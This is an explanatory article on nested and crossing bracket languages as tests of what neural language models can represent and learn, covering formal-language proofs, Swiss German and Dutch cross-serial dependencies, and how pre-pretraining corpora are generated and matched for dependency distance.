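# Nested and crossing brackets as tests of what neural language models can represent and learn

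## What are nested and crossing brackets, and what in human language do they stand for?

Nested brackets and crossing brackets are two artificial languages that researchers use to test neural language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. In both languages, every bracket that opens must later close. In the nested language only the most recently opened bracket can close, as in arithmetic or computer code, while in the crossing language any open bracket can close, so pairs may overlap. This difference makes the nested language context-free and puts the crossing language in a different class of formal complexity. Each language copies a pattern that occurs in real sentences. Researchers compare networks on the two in the hope of learning which patterns a network can handle and which prepare it for a language like English.

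### Strings, dependencies and depth

A formal language is a set of strings, and a string is a finite row of symbols, which need not mean anything. The set has structure because some positions in a string constrain others. Öttl, Jäger and Kaup (2015), in *Does Formal Complexity Reflect Cognitive Complexity?*, define two positions as dependent if a change at one forces a change at the other to keep the string in the language. In "It either rains or snows", a writer who replaces "either" with "neither" must also replace "or" with "nor". Similarly, if a ( changes to a [, its partner must change to a ].

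For brackets, then, a dependency is the link between an opening symbol and the symbol that closes it. Here is a short string with its two dependencies as arcs:

```
┌───────────┐
│   ┌───┐   │
(   [   ]   )
1   2   3   4     position
1   2   1   0     brackets still open after this symbol
```

The dependency distance is the position of the closing symbol minus that of the opening one, so it is 3 for the round pair and 1 for the square pair. The bottom row gives the depth, which is the number of brackets open at each point. The depth reaches 2 in this example and ends at 0, as it does in any complete string.

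### The two closing rules

Swap the last two symbols and the arcs cross:

```
nested              crossing
┌───────────┐       ┌───────┐
│   ┌───┐   │       │   ┌───┼───┐
(   [   ]   )       (   [   )   ]
```

After `( [`, the nested rule allows only one closing symbol, `]`, because the square bracket opened last. The crossing rule allows either `]` or `)`. The strings `( [ ] )` and `( [ ) ]` have the same depths, but the distances between matching brackets are 3 and 1 in the first and 2 and 2 in the second. When three brackets open in a row, nesting gives distances of 5, 3 and 1, while closing them in the order they opened gives 3, 3 and 3.

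The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) defines the crossing language as the strings in which each bracket type balances when all the other types are erased. Both ( [ ) ] and [ ( ] ) pass this test, since each leaves ( ) and [ ]. The string ] ) [ (, a counterexample in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025), fails because its brackets close before they open. The test can also be done by counting each type separately from left to right. The closing brackets of a type may never outnumber its opening brackets, and the two totals must be equal at the end.

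The crossing rule can leave it unclear which opening bracket a closing bracket matches. In ( [ ( ] ) ), two round brackets are open when the first ) arrives, and it could close either one. Under the nested rule, a closing bracket always matches the most recently opened bracket that is still open.

Every nested string is also a crossing string, because the crossing rule permits every move that the nested rule does. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, call nested strings "exponentially unlikely" members of their crossing language. The nested share falls as strings get longer. With two bracket types and two pairs, eight of the ten crossing strings are nested, and the exceptions are ( [ ) ] and [ ( ] ). With ten pairs, the nested share is below 2%. With only one bracket type, the two languages are the same, as *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to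 Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) notes, because all closing brackets look alike and any balanced string can therefore be read as nested.

A keyboard has three or four types of bracket, but the experiments use many more and write them as numbers. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) describes a set-up with 128 types, in which token 81 opens a pair and token 209 closes it. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky used 250 types.

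Papers use different names for these languages. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, call the nested language k-Dyck, after the mathematician Walther von Dyck, with k for the number of bracket types. They call the crossing language k-Shuffle Dyck, because its strings can be made by interleaving several strings that each use one bracket type. The 2020 and 2025 papers on counting call it Shuffle-k. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky call the two languages NEST and CROSS. An earlier study by Ri and Tsuruoka (2022) uses "Nesting Dependency" and "Flat Dependency", which Riazhskykh and colleagues equate with NEST and CROSS. "Flat" is misleading, because crossing strings can reach any depth in the sense defined above.

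### The sentences behind the brackets

Nesting appears in English when one clause sits in the middle of another, which linguists call centre embedding. Öttl and colleagues build up this example, with matching numbers on each subject and its verb:

> The cat₁ that the dogs₂ that the lady₃ owns₃ know₂ runs₁.

In "The cat that the dogs that the lady owns know runs", the lady owns the dogs, the dogs know the cat, and the cat runs. The three subjects correspond to opening brackets, and their verbs correspond to closing brackets in reverse order, which gives ( [ { } ] ). The links between subjects and verbs are dependencies by the definition above, because English verbs agree with their subjects in number. If "cat" becomes "cats", then "runs", nine words later, must become "run". English grammar sets no limit on how many such clauses a speaker may nest, although readers soon lose track.

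Crossing is rarer, and its standard example comes from Swiss German. Shieber (1985), in *Evidence Against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language*, gives this subordinate clause, to be imagined after "Jan says that":

| Swiss German | mer | d'chind | em Hans | es huus | lönd | hälfe | aastriiche |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word for word | we | the children (accusative) | Hans (dative) | the house (accusative) | let | help | paint |

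It means "we let the children help Hans paint the house". The objects come in a row, and their verbs follow in the same order: "let" goes with the children, "help" with Hans, and "paint" with the house. Written as brackets, the pattern is ( [ { ) ] }, and a line drawn from each object to its verb crosses the other two. Linguists call such links cross-serial dependencies.

The forms of the words again show the links. The Swiss German verb for "help" takes a dative object, and the verb for "let" takes an accusative one. Speakers reject the clause if the accusative "de Hans" replaces the dative "em Hans". Shieber asked four native speakers individually to judge 62 clauses, and all four agreed on the vast majority. Shieber concedes that this was not a controlled experiment, but the judgements were clear even for clauses as long as this one. The same speakers also accept a nested order, in a version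 of "we helped Hans paint the house" where "paint" comes before "helped".

Dutch and German divide the two patterns between them. Yadav, Frank and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting processing complexity of nested and cross-serial dependencies*, set the same sentence, "Hans has seen Peter help the children swim", side by side in each:

| Dutch | Hans | heeft | Peter | de kinderen | zien | helpen | zwemmen |
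|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word for word | Hans | has | Peter | the children | seen | help | swim |
| **German** | Hans | hat | Peter | den Kindern | schwimmen | helfen | sehen |
| **word for word** | Hans | has | Peter | the children | swim | help | seen |

In a clause meaning "that Hans sees Peter help the children swim", Dutch puts the verbs in the same order as their nouns, so the links between nouns and verbs cross. German reverses the order of the verbs, so the links nest. Kallmeyer and Bladier (2018) explain in the lecture slides *Parsing Beyond Context-Free Grammars* that Dutch nouns carry no case marking, so exchanging two of them usually yields another grammatical sentence with a different meaning. The crossing depends on who does what, which the sequence of words alone does not reveal. This is why Swiss German, which marks case, became the standard example.

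The nested language captures the order of the links in a centre-embedded sentence, but not everything about them. An inner pair of brackets gives no information about the outer pair, whereas the inner clause in "The cat the dog chased ran" also tells the listener which cat is meant, as Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025) point out in *Do Humans Use Push-Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center-Embedded Sequences?*

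The crossing language is a looser fit. A cross-serial verb cluster, like the one in the Dutch sentence above, follows a strict first-in, first-out order. A queue stores items this way, whereas a stack releases the last item in first. The crossing language requires neither order, so it accepts ( [ { ) ] }, ( [ { } ] ) and any other order of closing brackets. The copy language is closer to the verb cluster. It contains all strings formed by writing some string twice in a row, such as 123123, so every link is cross-serial. In *Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages*, Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023) describe the linguist Aravind Joshi's argument that a grammar for human language should cover the limited crossing of Dutch and Swiss German but exclude free scrambling, where symbols need only match in number. By that standard, the crossing language is too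 permissive.

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, at least, intended that looseness. They wanted links with almost no restriction on where the partner may appear, and they were not thinking only of verb clusters. A pronoun and the person it refers to, for example, can stand on either side of other such pairs. It therefore seems best to read the crossing language as a model of links that are free to cross, rather than as a small model of Dutch.

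### How a language model meets the brackets

A language model takes the tokens so far (words, pieces of words, or here brackets) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The experiments use two main designs. The first is the recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-length list of numbers at each step. That list has to hold all the information about the open brackets that the network will need later. The usual version is the LSTM (long short-term memory).

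A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a separate list of numbers for every token it has processed. In a step called attention, it compares the current token with each earlier one, assigns each earlier token a weight, and combines their information in proportion to those weights. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. A head can in principle link a closing bracket directly to its opener, however many symbols lie between them.

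Both designs learn by predicting the next token. The measure of error is the loss, which Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, write for a string x as

L(x) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

and average over the strings of a corpus. At each position t one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came, and adds up the negative logarithms. A token the model was sure of costs nothing, and a surprise costs a lot. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to bring the loss down.

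Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it expresses the same information on another scale. A model that assigns every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a loss of about 3.0 per token and a perplexity of 20, the same as if it picked uniformly at random among 20 options.

The lowest possible loss differs between the nested and crossing bracket languages. Suppose every string has exactly four symbols, and crossing strings close in either order equally often. After ( [, a perfect model of the nested language gives ] a probability of 1, so its loss on the next symbol is zero. In the crossing language more than one closer can be legal, as *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) observes, so here a perfect model gives ] and ) a probability of 1/2 each. Its loss on that symbol is log 2, about 0.69, and its perplexity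 is 2. A higher loss on crossing strings therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned them less well.

### Three separate questions

A network can represent the rule if some setting of its weights gives the correct answer for every string, however long. Whether such a setting exists is a question for proof, and answering it doesn't require training a network.

Training may not find such a setting, because a network sees only a finite number of strings and may learn a shortcut that works only for strings like those. Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld therefore tested their networks both on new strings of the lengths seen in training and on longer ones. Their transformers did well on the familiar lengths but did worse than LSTMs on the longer strings.

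The remaining question is whether practice on brackets, which researchers call pre-pretraining, helps a model learn human language. A program generates bracket strings, a network with random weights trains on them briefly, and its resulting weights become the starting point for ordinary training on text. If this network then learns faster than one that was not trained on brackets, the practice gave it a useful inductive bias, a leaning towards certain patterns before it has seen any text. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky took up the method because researchers cannot change a child's predispositions and observe the effect. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text in English, Japanese and Basque, and compared bracket languages only within each human language, since perplexities on different texts are not comparable. They acknowledge that perplexity is a coarse measure that does not show which parts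 of a language a model has learned better.

Hu and colleagues propose that practice on an artificial language helps most when the language has hierarchical dependencies like those in human language, and when a transformer can learn it in a way that carries over to longer strings. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran the largest test so far, on models of up to 7 billion weights. They find that practice on crossing brackets still helps at that size, but find no consistent evidence that what carries over is grammar.

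## Why is nesting context-free and crossing not?

A context-free grammar is a list of rules, each of which replaces one symbol with a string, whatever stands on either side of it. A language is context-free if some such grammar generates all of its strings and no others. For the nested language, Hu and colleagues need only two lines:

```
S → (ᵢ S )ᵢ S      one such rule for each bracket type i
S → ε
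```

Here S stands for "any nested string" and ε is the empty string. The first line produces an opening bracket, a nested string inside it, the matching closing bracket, and another nested string after it. The grammar builds `( [ ] )` like this:

```
S  ⇒  ( S ) S  ⇒  ( [ S ] S ) S  ⇒  ( [ ] )
```

The last step erases the three remaining S's. Each rule adds an opening bracket and its partner together, and everything that later appears between them comes from the S inside, so no pair can cross another.

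A machine with a single stack can check the same language from left to right. It puts each opening bracket on top of the stack. At a closing bracket, it removes the top item if the types match and rejects the string if they do not. It accepts if the stack is empty at the end.

| symbol read | ( | [ | ] | ( | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stack afterwards | ( | ( [ | ( | ( ( | ( | empty |

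On `( [ ) ]` this machine stops at the third symbol, because the square bracket lies on top of the round one it has to match. This example gives the intuition for the difference between the two languages, but it isn't a proof, because it doesn't rule out a machine that uses its stack in some other way.

### The Chomsky–Schützenberger theorem

Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that a language L is context-free exactly when

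L = h(D ∩ R)

for some nested language D, some regular language R and some homomorphism h. A regular language is one that a machine with a fixed number of states, and no other memory, can recognise. A homomorphism replaces each symbol with a fixed string, which may be empty.

Even-length palindromes over the letters a and b, such as abba, can be obtained from nested brackets. Let D be the language of nested round and square brackets, and let R be the set of strings in which every opening bracket comes before every closing one. D ∩ R contains strings such as `( [ ] )`. Let h replace each round bracket with a and each square bracket with b. Then h maps `( [ ] )` to abba, and every other even-length palindrome comes from a string in D ∩ R in the same way.

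The theorem makes the nested language the standard example of context-free structure. Any structure in a context-free language beyond a finite-state pattern and a change of symbols comes from nested brackets. But a network can master the brackets without mastering every context-free language, because the change of symbols, h, can hide information, such as which symbols open and which close. Someone reading abba from left to right has to guess where the middle is, whereas in `( [ ] )` the first closing bracket marks it.

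### The proof for crossing brackets

To show that no grammar of this kind generates the crossing language, one needs a property that all context-free languages share. The pumping lemma supplies it. For every context-free language there is a number p such that any string in the language with at least p symbols splits into five parts, uvwxy, where

1. vwx has at most p symbols,
2. v and x are not both empty, and
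3. the string u vⁱ w xⁱ y is also in the language for every i ≥ 0.

The lemma holds because a grammar has only finitely many symbols to rewrite, so in the derivation of a long string, one of them must reappear in the expansion of an earlier copy of itself. The steps between the two copies can be repeated or left out, which repeats or removes v and x together.

The proof also uses the fact that the strings shared by a context-free language and a regular language always form a context-free language. Suppose, then, that the crossing language is context-free, and keep only those of its strings that fit the regular pattern `(* [* )* ]*`, where a star means "any number, including none". What remains is

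L = { (ⁿ [ᵐ )ⁿ ]ᵐ : n, m ≥ 0 }

or n round openers, m square openers, n round closers and m square closers. L would have to be context-free too. Now set both n and m to p, which gives a string of four blocks with p symbols in each, and split it as the lemma says. Since vwx has at most p symbols, it cannot reach across a whole block into the next, so it touches at most two neighbouring blocks. Deleting v and x (the case i = 0) must leave a string in L.

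| vwx lies within | blocks that may shrink | their partner blocks, still p long |
|---|---|---|
| the first two blocks | `(` and `[` | `)` and `]` |
| the middle two | `[` and `)` | `]` and `(` |
| the last two | `)` and `]` | `(` and `[` |

The deletion shortens at least one block but not its partner, so their lengths no longer match and the new string is not in L. This contradicts the lemma, so the crossing language is not context-free. The same argument fails for nested brackets because partner blocks can be next to each other. In (ᵖ [ᵖ ]ᵖ )ᵖ, we can choose v and x to be the two innermost square brackets, and removing or repeating both leaves the brackets correctly nested.

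A more general theorem gives the same result. *Shuffles of Context-Free Languages along Regular Trajectories* (Barloy, Cadilhac and Ockerlund, 2026) cites Latteux's proof, from the late 1970s, that interleaving two context-free languages with no symbols in common produces a context-free language only if at least one of the two is regular. The crossing language with two bracket types interleaves two one-type bracket languages, and neither is regular, because recognizing either one requires counting without limit.

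### Why containing cross-serial strings is not enough

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky give a shorter argument that the crossing language is not context-free: it includes arbitrarily long cross-serial strings, in which brackets close in the order they opened, and such structures are not context-free. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the argument, because the set of all bracket strings contains the same cross-serial strings and is context-free. A machine with one state recognises that set by accepting everything. Shieber, whom they cite, warns against this inference.

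The missing step is to intersect the language with the regular pattern `(* [* )* ]*`, which sorts the brackets by type. It then remains only to check that each type has as many closing brackets as opening ones. A pattern that only required all opening brackets to come before all closing ones would let through nested strings as well as cross-serial ones.

Hu and colleagues give the full pumping proof for two bracket types. They extend the result to more types by noting that the larger language contains the two-type one. This is the same faulty inference, since a context-free language can contain one that is not context-free. The argument is easy to repair by intersecting the larger language with the pattern `(* [* )* ]*`, which leaves only strings of round and square brackets, however many other types the language has.

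Linguists had made similar mistakes about human language. In *Natural Languages and Context-Free Languages*, Pullum and Gazdar (1982) rejected all five published arguments that some human language is not context-free. One was Chomsky's claim that English comparatives such as "That one is wider than this one is deep" require the two adjectives to differ, and that no context-free grammar can enforce this. Pullum and Gazdar replied that the version with "wide" twice is grammatical, and they wrote a context-free grammar for a language whose two halves must differ. Such a grammar is possible because the halves need to differ in only one place, whereas equal halves must match everywhere. For a sound proof that a language is not context-free, they recommended filtering the language with a regular pattern and then simplifying it with a homomorphism.

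### Swiss German and the copy language

Shieber applied that method to Swiss German, where "let" takes an accusative object and "help" a dative one. The filter keeps sentences of the form

> Jan säit das mer (d'chind)\* (em Hans)\* es huus haend wele (laa)\* (hälfe)\* aastriiche

One of them means "Jan says that we have wanted to let the children help Hans paint the ...". The homomorphism writes a for "d'chind" (the children, accusative), b for "em Hans" (dative), c for "laa" (let) and d for "hälfe" (help). Without the fixed words, what remains is

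{ aᵐ bⁿ cᵐ dⁿ }

because the number of accusative nouns must equal the number of verbs that take the accusative, and likewise for the dative. Write brackets for the four letters and this is L from the proof above, apart from whether a block may be empty. So Swiss German is not context-free either.

The filter removes any other orders, including the nested ones that Swiss German also allows. The proof requires only that speakers reject every order in which the cases fail to match. Shieber adds that it makes no difference whether the links in meaning cross. The argument therefore shows that Swiss German is not context-free, but it does not show that the verbs must come in the same order as their nouns. In that respect, Swiss German fits the permissive crossing language as well as a strict queue.

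The same proof shows that the copy language, made of strings ww, is not context-free. Its strings of the form "some a's, some b's, some a's, some b's" are exactly aⁿ bᵐ aⁿ bᵐ, so each block must again match the block two places away. The proof requires that the copied string can be arbitrarily long. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky trained one comparison model on text in which every block of ten random tokens appears twice, and that language is regular because a finite memory can hold ten tokens.

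### Is the crossing language mildly context-sensitive?

Linguists have looked for a class of languages that fits human language and lies between the context-free languages and the much larger class of context-sensitive ones. *On the Kanazawa-Salvati Conjecture* (Yuyama, 2026) lists the three properties by which Joshi roughly characterised such "mildly context-sensitive" grammars: they allow limited cross-serial dependencies, the gaps between successive string lengths stay below a fixed limit, and their strings can be parsed in polynomial time.

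Multiple context-free grammars are a common way to make this precise. A symbol in such a grammar can stand for several separate pieces of string, which grow together. Two pieces are enough for the copy language over a and b:

```
A(ε, ε)
A(xa, ya) ← A(x, y)
A(xb, yb) ← A(x, y)
S(xy)     ← A(x, y)
```

The arrow means "if". The second line adds an a to both halves, the third adds a b to both, and the last joins the halves. Yuyama gives a similar grammar for the Swiss German pattern.

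For crossing brackets, the answer depends on the rule that a bracket must open before it closes. Without that rule, a string needs only equal numbers of ( and ) and equal numbers of [ and ], in any order. Salvati proved that this looser language is multiple context-free for two bracket types, and *The Word Problem of ℤⁿ Is a Multiple Context-Free Language* (2017) extends the result to any number of types. Well-nested grammars are a stricter class that limits how the pieces may interlock, and some linguists think this class is closer to Joshi's idea. Yuyama proved that no well-nested grammar generates the looser language with three or more types, but left the case of two types open.

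With the opening rule restored, the language is no longer multiple context-free, even for two types. The proof turns brackets into a doubling device. Begin with one `(` and add any number of rounds, each consisting of

1. any number of `) [`, which exchanges an open round bracket for a square one,
2. any number of `] ( (`, which exchanges an open square bracket for two round ones, and
3. the letter a, to mark the end of the round.

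Finish with a row of b's, each standing for a closing round bracket. A round can at most double the number of open brackets, so after n rounds there are between 1 and 2ⁿ of them, and every number in that range is possible. Erasing the brackets leaves

{ aⁿ bᵐ : 1 ≤ m ≤ 2ⁿ }

Each step in this construction is an intersection with a regular language, a homomorphism or an inverse homomorphism. Conrado, Kjelstrøm and colleagues (2024) note in *Program Analysis via Multiple Context Free Language Reachability* that applying any of these operations to a multiple context-free language produces another multiple context-free language. So if the crossing language were multiple context-free, the a-and-b language would be too.

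A multiple context-free grammar cannot generate a language that allows up to 2ⁿ b's, and no more, in a string with n a's. Any such grammar can be rewritten so that no rule discards a piece. Joining the pieces of each symbol then gives an ordinary context-free grammar whose strings contain the same letters in the same numbers, though perhaps in another order. For instance, the rule A(xa, ya) ← A(x, y) becomes A → A a a. The pumping lemma applies to the new grammar, so consider one of its strings with n a's and 2ⁿ b's, where n is large. If the pumped parts v and x contain no a, repeating them adds b's beyond the limit. If they do contain an a, deleting them at least halves the limit but removes at most p of the b's, which leaves too many.

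The crossing language has two of Joshi's properties. Its strings come in every even length, and a program can check a string in a single pass by counting. It lacks the third property, a limit on crossing.

### A higher class can need less memory

Crossing brackets take less memory to track than nested brackets, even though their language is beyond context-free. A reader of crossing brackets needs only a count of the open brackets of each type, while a reader of nested brackets must also remember the order in which they were opened.

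With two types and at most three open brackets, the possible memories are few enough to list:

| open brackets | stack contents | how many | counters (round, square) | how many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | 1 | 0,0 | 1 |
| 1 | `(` `[` | 2 | 1,0 · 0,1 | 2 |
| 2 | `((` `([` `[(` `[[` | 4 | 2,0 · 1,1 · 0,2 | 3 |
| 3 | every row of three | 8 | 3,0 · 2,1 · 1,2 · 0,3 | 4 |
| **total** | | **15** | | **10** |

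With t open brackets of k types, there are kᵗ possible stacks but only C(t + k − 1, k − 1) possible counter settings, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. For 100 open brackets of two types, storing the stack takes 100 bits and storing the counters takes 7.

Hu and colleagues express this as a message between two people. Alice sees the first half of a string, Bob sees the second, and Alice must send Bob enough information to decide whether the whole string is in the language. For nested brackets and the copy language, the message grows in proportion to the string's length. For crossing brackets, it grows only with the logarithm of the length, which they use to sort the languages by what a transformer can compute.

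The gap in memory between nested and crossing brackets is narrower at the depths that occur in training. Hu and colleagues' program for crossing strings uses 64 bracket types and allows at most 16 open brackets. Those limits permit about 8 × 10²⁸ stacks and 2.7 × 10¹⁶ counter settings, so storing a stack takes about 96 bits and storing the counters takes about 55.

The classes describe the kind of storage a language needs, regardless of the amount, so they do not rank languages by memory use. A stack can grow without limit, but only its top item is accessible. Counters make the count for every bracket type available at any time, without recording the order in which the brackets opened. A fixed set of counters that move by one step per symbol cannot replace a stack, because the number of settings they can reach grows far more slowly with input length than the number of possible stacks.

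### A limit on depth removes the difference

If no more than three brackets may be open at once, the 15 stacks or the 10 counter settings in the table can serve as the states of a finite machine, with one more state for rejected strings. Both languages are then regular and therefore context-free. The same holds for any fixed limit, however large. The pumping proof does not apply to these limited languages, because it uses blocks longer than any fixed limit.

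Shieber considers this objection for Swiss German, because speakers' judgements weaken when a sentence has well over three embedded clauses. He concedes that the language would be context-free if speakers could stack only five clauses, or a hundred. But he replies that the same reasoning would make every human language finite, which would leave nothing to debate about whether human languages are context-free.

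That reply holds for an idealised grammar but not for a training corpus, which always has a maximum depth even if its generator sets no limit. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky rightly say that the rarity of very long dependencies does not change the class of the language, but their models read at most 512 tokens at a time. A finite-state rule can fit any finite set of strings as well as the unlimited rule does. So if training on crossing brackets helps a network more than training on nested ones, the cause must be some property of finite strings, such as how many brackets may legally close next or how far each bracket is from its partner.

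## What does matching dependency distances control, and what does it leave free?

Both bracket languages contain infinitely many strings, so every experiment depends on a program that chooses which ones a network will see. Two programs can follow the same closing rule and still produce very different text, with most paired brackets adjacent in one corpus and a dozen tokens apart in the other. If training on crossing brackets then helps more than training on nested ones, the cause could be the crossing or just the distances. Researchers have tried to resolve this by matching either the distances or the depth of the two corpora. The two methods are not equivalent, and both leave other differences in place.

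### How the programs write their strings

The nested generators all work in much the same way. At each step, the program opens a bracket of a random type with probability p and otherwise closes the bracket on top of the stack. If the stack is empty, it has to open one. The crossing generators vary more, because the rule "any open bracket may close" does not determine which one closes.

*Learning Music Helps You Read* (Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, 2020) contains the earliest comparison. In its nested corpus, the distances came from a coin with p = 0.4. For the crossing corpus, the program drew a token and a distance d at position t, then wrote the token at both t and t + d. It drew these distances from a Spanish treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammatical links marked. The two corpora were equally useful for learning Spanish, but the tie is hard to interpret because both the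 closing rule and the distances differed.

Three years later, the same researchers matched the distances in *Pretrain on just structure* (Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, 2023), the first version of *Injecting structural hints*. They measured the distances between paired brackets in their nested strings and placed the crossing partners so that their distances followed the same distribution. They also gave both corpora the same 250 bracket types, with the same frequencies, chosen to imitate a human vocabulary. The r-th most common type has a probability proportional to 1/(r + 2.7), so a few types are very common and most are rare.

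Hu and colleagues matched depth instead. Their program tosses a fair coin to decide whether to open or close a bracket, but it must close one when 16 are open. When it closes a bracket in a crossing string, it picks with equal probability among the types that have at least one bracket open. Riazhskykh and colleagues followed this approach with 64 and 128 types, generating 16,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens for each corpus.

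In *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages* (Budnikov and Yamshchikov, 2025), the generator chooses which bracket to close by picking evenly among open brackets rather than open types, so a type that is open twice is twice as likely to close as one that is open once. Budnikov and Yamshchikov also did not match dependency distances.

| study | chance of opening | types | which bracket closes in a crossing string | end of the sequence |
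|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, 2023 | 0.49 | 250 | the one whose distance, drawn from the nested distribution, has run out | 512 tokens |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.5, at most 16 open | 64 | any open type, evenly | cut at 2,048 tokens |
| Budnikov and Yamshchikov | 0.4 | 250 | any open bracket, evenly | forced closing before token 512 |

### Where the nested distances come from

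The coin alone determines how far apart nested partners fall. Suppose a bracket opens and its partner comes 2n + 1 positions later. The 2n symbols between them must form a complete nested string of n pairs, because nothing inside can stay open when the outer bracket closes. The program therefore opens n times and closes n times, and then closes once more. Any particular pattern of these steps has probability pⁿqⁿ⁺¹, where q = 1 − p. The number of patterns is the Catalan number Cₙ, which counts the ways to arrange n pairs of a single bracket type and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. So

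P(distance = 2n + 1) = Cₙ pⁿ qⁿ⁺¹

In nested brackets, the distance from an opening bracket to its match is a first-passage time in probability theory. The depth follows a random walk, moving up or down one step at a time, and the distance is the number of steps the walk takes to fall below the level it reached when the bracket opened.

A shorter argument gives the mean, m. After a bracket opens, the program's next step either closes it, with probability q, or opens another, with probability p. If it opens another, the program needs on average m further steps to close the new bracket and m more to close the old one. Counting the first step, m = 1 + 2pm, so m = 1/(1 − 2p).

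| chance of opening | distance 1 | distance 3 | distance 5 | mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.144 | 0.069 | 5 |
| 0.49 | 0.510 | 0.127 | 0.064 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.063 | infinite |

The short distances hardly change between p = 0.4 and p = 0.49, but the mean grows tenfold because of rare, very long links. At p = 0.49, about 2% of brackets would be more than 512 positions from their partners, and these account for roughly two thirds of the mean. A network with 512-token inputs never receives both brackets of such a pair. Excluding these pairs lowers the mean from 50 to about 17, so the mean of 50 holds for the rule but not for the network's input.

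Papadimitriou and Jurafsky noted in 2020 that the chance of opening a bracket must stay below one half, because otherwise the expected depth grows without end. Hu and colleagues use exactly one half, and their cap of 16 open brackets keeps the distances finite.

Sequence ends cause a smaller distortion. A nested string that starts empty and stops at exactly 512 tokens, with p = 0.49, leaves about 13 brackets open on average, or 5% of those it opened. Hu and colleagues' generator leaves an average of 8 open out of more than a thousand opened. They note in a code comment that the last string may be invalid for this reason, but that this caused no trouble in practice. Budnikov and Yamshchikov avoid the problem by having the program close brackets once the remaining space runs short. Their strings are all complete, but a network with position information can then predict that only closing brackets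 are left.

### Equal depth gives equal means and unequal distances

Matching depth looks as if it should match distance as well, and for the mean it does. The distances in a string add up as follows:

total distance = (sum of closing positions) − (sum of opening positions)

The total dependency distance is the sum of the closing positions minus the sum of the opening positions, so it doesn't depend on how the brackets are paired. In both `( [ ] )` and `( [ ) ]`, positions 1 and 2 open and positions 3 and 4 close, so the total is 7 − 3 = 4. The individual distances are 3 and 1 in the nested string, and 2 and 2 in the crossing one. Two corpora with the same pattern of opening and closing brackets therefore have the same mean distance.

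The total distance also equals the sum of the depths over all positions. Each bracket pair adds one to the depth from its opening bracket until just before its closing bracket, and the number of positions in that span is the pair's distance. Half of the symbols in a complete string are opening brackets, so the mean distance is twice the mean depth. In the program of Hu and colleagues, for example, the depth ranges from 0 to 16 and takes each value about equally often, so the mean depth is 8 and the mean distance is 16, whether or not the brackets nest.

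They describe their nesting depths as following a "harmonic distribution". That fits the maximum depth of each complete stretch, because when a fair coin decides whether to open or close a bracket, the depth reaches h before all the brackets close with probability 1/h. But the depth at a randomly chosen position is close to uniform.

The pairing does affect how the distances spread around their mean. If two crossing links exchange closing positions, they become nested, with the outer link longer than either original link and the inner one shorter than either. Every such exchange widens the spread, so for a given pattern of opening and closing, nesting produces the widest possible spread and closing brackets in the order they opened produces the narrowest. Drawing the closing bracket at random produces a spread between these two.

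In the corpora that researchers have used, nested brackets are much more likely than crossing brackets to be next to their partners. Under the rules of Hu and colleagues, with the same cap on depth, 53% of nested brackets have their partner in the next position, compared with about 11% of crossing brackets. At Budnikov and Yamshchikov's setting, the shares are 60% and 33%. In nested strings, a few very long links offset the short ones, while crossing strings have more links of medium length.

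Differences in dependency distance could distort a comparison between nested and crossing corpora in either direction. A network trained on nested strings can lower its loss a good deal by attending to the last token or two, and it might keep doing so on English. That could help, because most linked words in human sentences are close together. It could also leave the network poor at finding anything farther back, which would favour the crossing corpus because it gives more practice at middling distances. Neither result would be evidence about the effect of crossing itself. Matching depth doesn't remove the problem, because it equalises only the mean distance, and a corpus of mostly short dependencies with a few very long ones can have the same mean of 16 as a corpus of middling ones.

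### Matching the whole distribution

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) say they matched dependency distances so that they could attribute any difference between the corpora to structure and not to the lengths of the links. If each distance between partners is as common in the crossing corpus as in the nested one, a general preference for short links cannot favour either corpus.

The simplest program that would do this moves from left to right. At each free position it writes an opening bracket, draws a distance from the nested distribution, and reserves the position that far ahead for the partner. However, two brackets can be assigned the same position for their partners. Suppose the program draws a distance of 5 for the bracket at position 1 and reserves position 6. If it then draws a distance of 3 for the bracket at position 3, that bracket's partner would also have to go at position 6.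 Such collisions are unlikely to be rare, since half of the positions in a finished string hold closing brackets and most distances are short, so the partners of neighbouring brackets have to fit into the same few positions.

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky mention only that they deviated slightly from the distribution to account for collisions. In *A Grammar-Based Method for Instilling Empirical Dependency Structure in LLMs*, Torstensson and Holmström (2025) set out to repeat part of the study but found neither dedicated code for the crossing corpus nor a precise enough description of it. They instead used NEST-MIX, another of the 2023 corpora, in which most pairs nest and a chosen fraction may cross. They report an opening-bracket probability of 0.49 and a length of exactly 512 tokens.

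The source of the distances is uncertain even for NEST-MIX. Torstensson and Holmström understood the lengths of its crossing links to come from a human language, but according to the 2023 description of the fully crossing corpus, they come from the nested strings. Torstensson and Holmström also object to drawing lengths from one overall distribution, because the lengths in real sentences depend on how long the sentence is. Their own generator draws a sentence length, then draws links at the positions where English sentences of that length have them. It can combine links that never occur together in a real sentence, so it does not preserve the pattern of crossing and nesting in human language.

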